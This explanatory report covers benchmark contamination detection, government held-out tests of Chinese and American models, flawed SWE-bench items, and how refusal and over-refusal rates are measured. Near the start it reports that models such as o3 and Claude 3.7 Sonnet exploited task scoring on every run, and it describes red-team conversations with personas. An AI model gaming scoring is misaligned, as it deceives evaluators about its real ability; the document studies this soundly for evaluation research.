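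The Berkeley team built its agent to look for such flaws, so its scores don't show that any published result came from cheating. But models sometimes cheat without being told to. According to Buntz, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring on every run of certain tasks where they could see how it worked.

If the held-out test uses the same scoring program as the public one, agents can exploit a flaw in that program on both tests, so the exploit doesn't cause a gap between the scores. If the testers fixed the flaw when they made the held-out test, agents that relied on it will score lower there. To tell this apart from memorisation, testers can score both tests with the repaired program and read the agents' transcripts. CAISI has too many transcripts for people to read, so it gives them to language models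 with a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, examples of what counts as cheating, and a category for anything not on the list. Testers can also submit an agent that does nothing, because a high score for that agent would show that the benchmark is faulty.

### Recall and the order of the questions

Once a tester has ruled out these explanations, separate evidence that the model was exposed to the test strengthens the case. The best place to look is the training data, but few outsiders can see it, and even a developer's own search can miss test material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a search that compared the full instructions of each training task with the test tasks but left out the reference answers and scoring criteria. Such a search could miss a document that gives away an answer without restating the question.

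A tester who can't see the training data can give the model the start of a public question and check whether it completes the rest. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word with web access turned off, it has almost certainly seen that text. One of the base models described earlier could reproduce about four fifths of GSM8K this way. Failing to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because models learn from many texts that they can't recite. Testers also have no general way to calculate how often a model that hasn't seen a short or formulaic question would produce it by chance.

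Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test whose false-positive rate is known. It uses the order of the questions. Suppose the ferry question comes just before one about a bakery in the published file. A model that trained on the file may have learned to expect the bakery question next. A model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer this order, provided that the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, does the same for m random shuffles, and calculates

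p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

If the model never saw the file, p falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, however the model otherwise behaves. With 99 shuffles, p can't go below 0.01, and lower values need more shuffles, which take a great deal of computation. The researchers therefore also split the file into blocks, compare the published order with the average across shuffles in each block, and test whether the difference is positive across blocks. This takes less computation and can give far smaller p-values, but the guarantee then holds only approximately.

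Oren and colleagues checked what the test can detect by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmark samples. The test detected all seven samples that they had inserted at least ten times and none of the three inserted once. In a further experiment, the test began to detect samples at around four copies.

They also ran the test on four well-known models and found little sign of contamination. The clearest result was that Mistral 7B assigned a higher probability to the published order of ARC's easier questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline significant after allowing for the number of tests. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B had a p-value of 0.51, although ConStat later estimated that it had an advantage of 8 points there, and the Mistral family also did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. These results can all be correct, because the order test detects repeated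 copies of the whole file and would miss paraphrases, scattered questions or practice on very similar problems.

The order test also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. If a benchmark's creators sorted the questions or left duplicates next to each other, a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having been trained on it. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files.

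### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. But a model can also predict a text well because the text is simple or resembles many others. To set a proper cut-off between suspicious and ordinary predictability, the tester needs comparable texts that the model certainly hasn't seen.

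Dekoninck and colleagues compared ConStat with five methods that look for test items in the training data. They gave four of the five an unrealistic advantage by setting their cut-offs on the half of the benchmark that the models hadn't trained on. These four still detected only 66% to 71% of the 61 contaminated models. The fifth, which didn't need a cut-off set this way, detected 16%. Some of the 61 had trained on paraphrases, which these methods aren't designed to find, and the comparison comes from ConStat's own developers. But even among models trained on the original wording, the fifth method detected only 22%.

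Reinforcement learning probably makes such methods even weaker, because it rewards the model for its answers and doesn't directly train it to predict the text of the question. A model could therefore benefit from test questions in its reinforcement-learning data, like the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data, without assigning unusually high probability to their wording.

### Planted markers and dates

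A benchmark's creators can make exposure easier to detect by preparing before publication. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds fake questions to the public file. Each contains one of several odd phrases, such as "Trust your intuition", and the answer key gives every question with that phrase the same letter, chosen at random. If the ferry question contained the phrase and the letter was A, the key would list A even though the correct answer, 756, is under B. A model that trains on the file learns to choose A whenever the phrase appears.

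The tester then checks, for each phrase, whether the model's most frequent choice matches the planted letter. A model that never saw the file can match only by luck. With B phrases and K answer options, the probability of at least t matches is

Σ C(B, j) (1/K)^j (1 − 1/K)^(B − j), summed from j = t to B

With eight phrases and ten options for each, the probability of seven or more matches by chance is about 7 in 10 million. This holds even for a model that always picks A when unsure, because the creators drew the letters at random.

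Cheng and colleagues trained five small models for one pass on a marked part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Before training, none of the models matched more than one of the eight planted letters, and afterwards each matched at least seven. In a separate demonstration, one pass of training on unmarked MMLU-Pro questions raised Llama 2 7B's score on them from 16.1% to 47.5%, so even one pass can badly distort a result.

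Planted markers are stronger evidence than canary strings. A model could have learned a canary from a blog post about evaluation, but it can learn the planted answers only from the marked questions or a copy of them. However, creators can't add markers to a benchmark that is already public. A developer could filter out the fake questions, and rewording the file might remove the phrases. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model that passes may therefore still have trained on the test.

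If all of a model's training data predates a question and its source, the model can't have trained on either. An older question could have been in the training data, but dates alone don't show that it was. OpenZeppelin, a company that checks blockchain software for security flaws, used dates as evidence in its 2026 audit of EVMbench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find such flaws. For a benchmark of known flaws, the relevant date is when someone first described each flaw publicly, which may be long before the benchmark's release.

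### When there is no gap

A developer can't prove that its model wasn't trained on a public test just by showing that the model does equally well on a held-out one. The held-out test may be too small, as in the example at the start of this section, where it couldn't have proven a 5-point advantage. It may also be too similar to the public test. On GSM8K, ConStat's comparison with reworded questions missed exactly the models that had trained on paraphrases or made only one pass through the data. Comparison with fresh questions caught all the models trained on GSM8K except one, which had gained only about 5 points.

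Fresh questions also fail to reveal training on the public test if that training raises scores on the whole type of question. When Olmo 3 was trained on half of MuSR, for example, it improved almost equally on the other half. Wang and Heckel's method has a similar effect. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half of their 500 MATH problems, and the models scored nearly the same on both halves. They reasonably take this as a sign that the models hadn't just memorised answers. But it also means that a developer could use test questions in reinforcement learning, without the answer key, and raise its model's score while leaving almost no gap between the public and held-out results.

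A new benchmark that tests the same skill in a different style can catch some of these cases, though the Phi-2 result shows that a change of style can easily create a score gap by itself. If the model's advantage carries over to the new benchmark and to practical work, the model has learned something useful, even if it learned it from the test.

None of these methods can show whether a company trained on a test intentionally. Planted markers can show that a model trained on the file, but not whether anyone at the company knew. Cheng and colleagues mention the allegation, which Meta denied, that the company deliberately trained Llama 4 on benchmark data. To settle such a dispute, investigators would need records of how the company chose and filtered its data, or testimony from the people who did the work.

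## What have held-out tests shown about developers' capability claims?

The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models in April 2026 according to its developer's results, and about eight months behind according to the US government's. CAISI (2026), the government's AI testing centre, published the longer estimate on 1 May and noted that some of its tests are not public. The two estimates rest on different sets of tests, which explains the disagreement at least as well as the possibility that DeepSeek trained the model on the public tests.

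### Two months or eight

CAISI expresses a model's ability in months by finding an American model that performs about equally well and counting the months since its release. From the results in DeepSeek's technical report, CAISI judged V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results, which DeepSeek might describe differently.

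The table gives the scores, in percent, on the nine benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
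| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and only a point lower on GPQA-Diamond. Most of its lag comes from ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which it was 14 to 17 points behind. DeepSeek's report includes none of these three tests. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few outsiders have seen the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But V4 Pro was nearly as far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 hacking challenges, so its weak results are not confined to secret tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of those challenges and estimated the full score.

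### One number for ability

CAISI combines the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In its one-parameter form, the probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI chose this simplest version, which it says predicts results well. More elaborate versions also estimate how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones.

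CAISI reports θ on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The method can compare models that took different tests because it accounts for the difficulty of each model's tasks. CAISI fitted it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

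The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. Opus 4.6 has the higher θ, so it should do better than V4 Pro on every test, but it did slightly worse on four of the nine. A single number averages over these differences, so it depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, so it has about three times the weight of a mathematics contest. The weighted averages are 63% for V4 Pro and 71% for Opus 4.6. Without ARC-AGI-2, they are 67% and 73%, so about 30% of the difference comes from that benchmark.

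The formula also has no term for whether a model has seen a task before. If all the models had trained on a public test to the same extent, the method would rate the test's tasks as easier, and the ranking would hardly change. If only DeepSeek had trained on it, the method would overestimate V4 Pro's ability, and the true lag would be longer than eight months.

### Three meanings of "inflated"

Calling a developer's score inflated can mean that the number is false, that the model had trained on the test, or that the developer chose to report the tests on which its model looks best. The number is accurate in the last two cases, so only the first is misreporting, and each claim needs different evidence.

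CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's result on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI did this to rule out mistakes in its own configuration, but the check also confirms DeepSeek's figure. It does not confirm the company's other figures, and it is less informative about tests in which a model works as an agent, because those scores also depend on the program around the model and on how long the model may work.

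CAISI gave every model the same agent program and a fixed budget of "weighted tokens". Each token a model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts another 2%. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones, or 5 million including repeats, uses 392,000 of the 500,000 weighted tokens allowed on SWE-bench Verified. A model that reasons at greater length runs out sooner. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices, so a developer's higher score on a test of this kind may still be accurate.

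The evidence best supports the explanation that DeepSeek chose tests favourable to V4 Pro. The model looks level with the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and falls behind on several that it did not. CAISI says it committed to its suite beforehand and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This matters because a tester who tries fifty benchmarks can make almost any model look bad by publishing the worst five. But CAISI's chart of the tests missing from DeepSeek's report shows only those on which V4 Pro lags, so the full table gives a fairer picture.

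DeepSeek's choice of tests may have been innocent. Developers often report the tests that customers know, and many well-known tests have become too easy to separate strong models. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.4 mini is about 500 points below GPT-5.5, but it scores within 10 percentage points of the larger model on all five science and mathematics tests. A developer could make a small model look close to the frontier by reporting accurate scores on only those five tests.

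The results of more recent comparisons also depend heavily on the test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals. The estimate is based on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a larger gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The leading Chinese model scored 47 there and the leading American one 65. LiveBench regularly adds new questions, so contamination probably doesn't explain its smaller gap.

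### SWE-bench Verified and PortBench

The case for contamination rests mainly on two software tests, the public SWE-bench Verified and the unreleased PortBench. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix real problems that users reported in 12 popular open-source projects. The projects' developers published their own fixes long ago, so a model's training data could have included both the problems and the solutions. In PortBench, the agent receives a command-line program and must write a version in another programming language. For example, it might receive a text-sorting tool in Python and have to write one in Rust that behaves identically.

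This table combines the May results with those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model. Scores are in percent and drops are in percentage points.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
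| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro. V4 Pro's drop is 2 points smaller than GPT-5.4 mini's, and GLM-5.2's is less than 2 points larger. Comparing the two Chinese models only with GPT-5.5 might therefore suggest too readily that the Chinese developers had trained on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 mini is not a proper reference model, because it may have been trained on the benchmark too. But if the drop measures contamination, then GPT-5.4 mini is contaminated as well as the Chinese models, and Opus 4.8 is far more contaminated than GPT-5.5.

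V4 Pro's 30-point drop is also uncertain by about 12 points either way, if the margins in the July table are standard errors, as the error bars in its charts are.

A drop in score between these two tests is hard to interpret because they differ so much, and a 30-point drop would be possible even if no model had seen either one. Fixing one fault in a large project takes different skills from rebuilding a whole program, and CAISI allows twice as many tokens for PortBench. A PortBench score is the highest share of hidden test cases that the new program passes, so a model can score 44% without producing any program that fully works.

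The scores of two Anthropic models could easily be misread. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the SWE-bench Verified score rose by 8 points while the PortBench score rose by less than one. The difference could come from exposure to the public test, extra practice at fixing bugs, or chance, because the PortBench scores are uncertain enough that the true gain could be around 12 points.

Z.ai described its model GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and said its capability was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. In the July report, CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but disputed the comparison with Anthropic's models because GLM-5.2 did much worse on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

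GLM-5.2 also scored 4 points below Opus 4.6 and 12 below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's runs. This public test alone was enough to cast doubt on Z.ai's comparison, though that comparison was for similar token use, which CAISI's fixed token budgets may not match. Across all domains, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's figures on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, so there is again no sign that Z.ai reported false numbers.

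### When the test is broken

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had developed SWE-bench Verified, published an audit of the benchmark and stopped recommending it. OpenAI found evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that reject correct solutions.

Such a flaw is easy to create by accident. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when a file is missing and asks for a clear error message. The original developer wrote "File not found", and the test checks for exactly those words. An agent that writes "No such file" fails the test even though it has solved the problem, while an agent that has memorized the original fix passes.

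OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If none of the 82 could be solved, no model could score above about 84%, but in CAISI's July table Opus 4.8 scored 87% and Mythos Preview 90%. The models may have memorized the published fixes, though other explanations are possible. A flawed test may accept some correct solutions and reject others, and CAISI used only 489 of the problems. CAISI also describes the score in its July report as the share of test cases passed, which could give partial credit.

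OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind, as a replacement. In July 2026, after auditing that benchmark as well, it withdrew the recommendation. Comparing a model's high score on the old test with its lower score on the new one therefore meant comparing results from two faulty tests.

Faulty test items can distort the gap between a model's scores on a public test and a new one. On the new test, they lower the score, as wrong answer keys in rewritten MATH problems would, and the gap looks like contamination. On the public test, a model can pass a faulty test case because it remembers the answer, which makes exposure look like skill. Before interpreting the scores, testers can guard against this by having experts examine the items that strong models fail.

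Outsiders can't examine PortBench this way, but the published scores show that Mythos Preview passed about 80% of the hidden test cases, so at most about a fifth can be impossible to pass. Impossible cases alone therefore can't explain why V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 passed fewer than half.

### A government that tests foreign rivals

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and critics can reasonably object that a government has judged its rivals' products with a test nobody else can run. It also works closely with the American companies in its comparisons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

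Several features of the evaluations partly address this objection. Seven of the nine benchmarks in the May evaluation are public, and so are V4 Pro's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat most of the work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, created ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro was furthest behind Opus 4.6. CAISI also used the Chinese developers' recommended settings. On the mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt written by Z.ai. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower, a difference that readers could easily have mistaken for a sign of contamination.

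CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose as the closest match in price and ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, had concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on both cost and performance.

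Other parts of the objection remain. CAISI says it chose its test suite in advance, but outsiders can't verify this, and a tester can favour one side when it designs the suite. By July, CAISI had also added ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, and dropped ARC-AGI-2, so the lags in the two reports are not strictly comparable. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but the July report describes it in two sentences and doesn't give the number of tasks.

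The testing method could give American developers an advantage. In the July assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. If the PortBench tasks leak through these queries, American developers will get them before Chinese developers do, though there is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic kept the tasks or trained on them.

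Politics also affects what the public sees. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* dates the halt to June 2026, and Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about it that month.

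CAISI nevertheless published assessments of two Chinese models in July, GLM-5.2 on the 17th (CAISI, 2026) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the 23rd. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship. A tester that chooses which reports to release can mislead readers even if every figure is correct, just as a developer can by choosing which benchmarks to report.

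In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), last updated on 12 August, the US government's CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested only the model's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

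These results suggest that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking, but its overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than other models' ratings. Scores can also differ between reports. GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench had been 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment earlier that month, with a margin of error of only 0.9 points. A difference of two or three points between evaluations may therefore come from the set-up, even when the test is public and the downloadable model is the same.

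By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 leading models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly. The company says it keeps the questions private because models overfit to widely distributed tests. The earlier concern about Scale AI both making tests and selling training data also applies to DualChem.

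## What does a reported refusal rate measure, and how can it be checked?

A refusal rate is the share of a stated set of harmful requests that a model declines. For n requests, it is

R = (1/n) Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if the judge, which may be a person or another model, counts the response to request i as a refusal, and 0 if not. The result depends on the requests, the judge and the settings under which the model ran, so a refusal rate quoted without them is hard to interpret.

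### A table from a 2026 system card

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, includes results for harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives some of these results as percentages.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
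|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 ± 0.73 | 99.53 ± 0.08 | 0 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 ± 0.16 | 98.54 ± 0.14 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67 ± 0.15 | 99.20 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 1.54 ± 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 ± 0.21 | 99.54 ± 0.07 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |

A harmless response doesn't help with the requested harm, so a model can score well by refusing or by steering the user somewhere safer. Over-refusal means declining a request that touches on a sensitive subject but is fine to answer. For the API columns, Anthropic ran the models without a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before the user's message). On claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, the system prompt includes safety instructions.

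With that system prompt, Fable 5.1's share of harmful responses falls from 5.33% to 0.47%. It also moves from worst of the four without a system prompt to practically level with the best on claude.ai. A company that builds its own product on the API should care more about the lower figure.

The same model's score can also change from one card to the next. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic put Fable 5's harmless rate on claude.ai at 98.51%. In September it reported 99.54%, which means about two thirds fewer harmful responses. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its evaluations. Fable 5's API figure didn't change, and neither did the claude.ai figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so a new system prompt for Fable 5 seems a likelier cause than new test requests. Comparisons over longer periods are even riskier. Fable 5.1's score is lower than the 98.76% that Anthropic's *Claude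 4.1 System Card* gives for Opus 4.1, but the difference is evidence of a decline only if the requests and the grading stayed the same.

### What changes the rate

A model can score very differently on single requests and whole conversations about the same subject. On suicide and self-harm, 99.3% of Fable 5.1's responses to single requests through the API were harmless. Anthropic also had another model play a user through whole conversations, with a persona and tactics devised by its policy experts. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of these conversations (±14 points). This standard is stricter because one lapse fails the whole conversation, but a reader who saw only the 99.3% would expect a much safer model.

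Judges can also disagree about a single response. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 declined to name the injection dose a user had asked for, then gave specific details on making an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many such responses because of their detail. A judge prompt in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) targets direct refusals, with phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", and would probably count the same response as a refusal. The labelling rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) probably would too, because they treat a response that looks helpful but withholds the core information as a refusal. Both sets of rules are meant for harmless requests, where withholding information is a fault.

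Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. The rate of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Many of the prompts describe legitimate research, so a high rate isn't necessarily a good one. Nine of 18 leading models often hedged but helped anyway when the subject was a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and a yes/no measure of refusal misses this. The researchers also tried four other system prompts on five of the models, using 36 of the 141 protein-design prompts. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

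Filters outside the model also affect the reported refusal rate. Of the Anthropic models' refusals, 99.8% came back with the same safety-policy code, so Weidener and colleagues concluded that their results reflected how they had accessed the models more than the models themselves. Anthropic's own table has the opposite limitation, because the company switched off the additional filters it uses in production.

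Finally, a model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If it complies with probability q on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it complies at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the chance that the model complies on each attempt, is 1%, a user who tries ten times has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. But a 1% failure rate could also mean that the model always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the others, in which case trying again wouldn't help. A test with one response per request can't distinguish these cases.

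### What an outsider would need to repeat the test

To reproduce the September table, an outsider would need:

- The requests, including the translations, and the weight of each policy area and language in the average. Next to the table, Anthropic gives the number of areas and the languages, but not the requests or how many there are.
- The model version and its settings. Anthropic used the final version with extended reasoning switched on. The outsider would also need the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, and the number of responses to each request.
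- The system prompt for the claude.ai column, which was a "near-final" version of the one used at launch.
- Access to the model without the production filters, which Anthropic would have to grant.
- The judge and its instructions, with a sample of responses that people have also labelled, so that the outsider can estimate how often the judge is wrong.
- The method behind the margins of error.

Anthropic's September card cites the July card for its methods, and the July card cites the one for Sonnet 5. Readers can roughly estimate the missing sample sizes from the margins of error. If the margins are 95% intervals and the responses are independent, Fable 5.1's API figure is based on about 3,600 responses and its claude.ai figure on about 28,000.

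A public list of harmful requests would soon end up in other developers' training data, so Anthropic has a good reason not to publish everything. It could instead give the material, under a confidentiality agreement, to an independent tester like the auditor suggested earlier for secret capability tests.

### Three different checks

An outsider can rerun the developer's test, build a matched test, or try a broader set of requests. A disagreement with the developer's figure means something different in each case.

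A rerun uses the same requests, settings and judge, so its results should match the published ones apart from chance. If they don't, some detail of the set-up differs, the developer has since changed the model, or the published figure is wrong. CAISI did such a rerun for a capability score, reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond. Agreement confirms the published figure only for the requests tested.

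A matched test uses new requests with the same subjects, languages and severity as the originals. A lower refusal rate on it suggests that training, or the developer's choice between versions, fitted the model to the original requests. The new requests must also be no harder to recognise as harmful. For example, "How do I open this lock without a key?" is harder to recognise as harmful than "How do I pick a lock so I can burgle a house?" because it doesn't state a criminal purpose. Reference models could reveal such a difference, as they do for capability tests, but suitable ones are hard to find because most chat models have had safety tuning and may have been trained on the same public collections of harmful requests. Whoever writes the matched test also needs to see the original requests.

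A broader test covers what the developer's set leaves out, such as other subjects, longer conversations or the requests people actually make. A lower rate on the broader test shows that the published figure is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use, though it doesn't contradict the developer's result. Suppose the developer's test gives 16 policy areas equal weight, and the model refuses 99% of requests in 15 of them and 80% in the last. The published rate is 97.8%. If half of all real harmful requests fall in the weak area, the model's refusal rate across all real harmful requests is only 89.5%.

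Finding such requests in ordinary traffic takes a lot of work because most conversations are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) addresses a similar problem by using a risk score to help select items and a language model to label them. An outsider would still need the developer's cooperation, since only the developer can see the traffic.

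### Training on known requests

Training a model to refuse a known harmful request is legitimate and useful, unlike training it on the answers to a mathematics test. But after that training, the model's response to the request no longer measures how it treats new harmful requests.

Suppose a developer finds that its model complies with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, trains it to refuse those 50, and repeats the test. The refusal rate rises from 95% to 100%. On new requests of the same kind, the rate might be anything from 95% to 100%, or lower if the training made the model less likely to refuse other harmful requests. To measure the rate on new requests, the developer has to set some aside beforehand and not use them to train the model or to choose between versions of it. It also has to keep paraphrases and translations of them out of the training data.

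A gap between the old and new requests therefore measures how far the safety tuning carries over to requests the model hasn't practised on. It isn't evidence of cheating, though a similar gap on a capability test might be. The developer would mislead readers only if it presented the 100% as the rate for harmful requests in general.

### How many requests a claim needs

If a model complies with a share p of harmful requests, the chance that it complies with none of n independently chosen ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

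p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Requests without a failure | Upper limit if all are independent | Upper limit if they come in groups of ten near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 0.25% |

A model that refuses all 30 requests in a test, the size of a CAISI cyber test described in the next section, could still comply with almost one in ten harmful requests. To claim a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 requests with no failures, or 473 with one failure.

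The last column shows what happens if each request appears in ten versions that the model always treats alike. The tester then has only 3, about 30 or 1,200 independent observations. Real near-copies are usually less alike than this. If m is the number of versions of each request and ρ the correlation between the results for two versions, the effective number of requests is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten versions of each request and a correlation of 0.5, 299 requests provide about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the upper limit is 5.4%. Translations of a request and repeated responses to it have the same effect. If a set of 12,000 consisted of about 1,700 requests, each in seven languages, the upper limit would be between 0.025% and 0.17%.

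*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) allows for related items when calculating margins of error. It compares reviews of 82 scientific papers and redraws whole papers at random 10,000 times, keeping everything that belongs to each paper together. A safety tester could redraw whole families of requests in the same way. This doesn't work if the model never failed, because every redrawn set would also contain no failures. In that case, the tester should count only the distinct requests.

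The width of a confidence interval can depend heavily on which responses are grouped as related. Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Grouping responses to the same prompt gives a 95% interval of 15 to 30, while grouping responses from the same model gives 6 to 78.

All these limits apply to requests drawn at random from some population, so they don't cover a person who keeps rewording a request until the model complies.

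### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When failures are rare, a judge's mistakes can outnumber them. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it lets through. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the share flagged and the true rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

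Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

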